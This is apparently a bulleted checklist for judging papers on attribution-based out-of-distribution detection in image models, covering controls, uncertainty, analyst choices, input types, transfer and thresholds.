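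- **Controls.** Check whether the gain disappears with shuffled attributions and with random weights, and whether an ensemble or an earlier layer provides the same gain.
- **Uncertainty.** Look for an interval around the difference, not around each AUROC, and for several training seeds. Count the OOD images as well as the seeds.
- **Choices.** Find out who chose the layer, score and direction of the alarm, and on which data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline image or too few IG steps.
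- **Inputs.** Look for separate results on near-OOD, far-OOD and misclassified inputs, and for anomalies of more than one appearance.
- **Transfer.** Check whether the detector kept its gain at a new site without refitting.
- **Threshold.** Look for the share of bad inputs caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, as well as AUROC.
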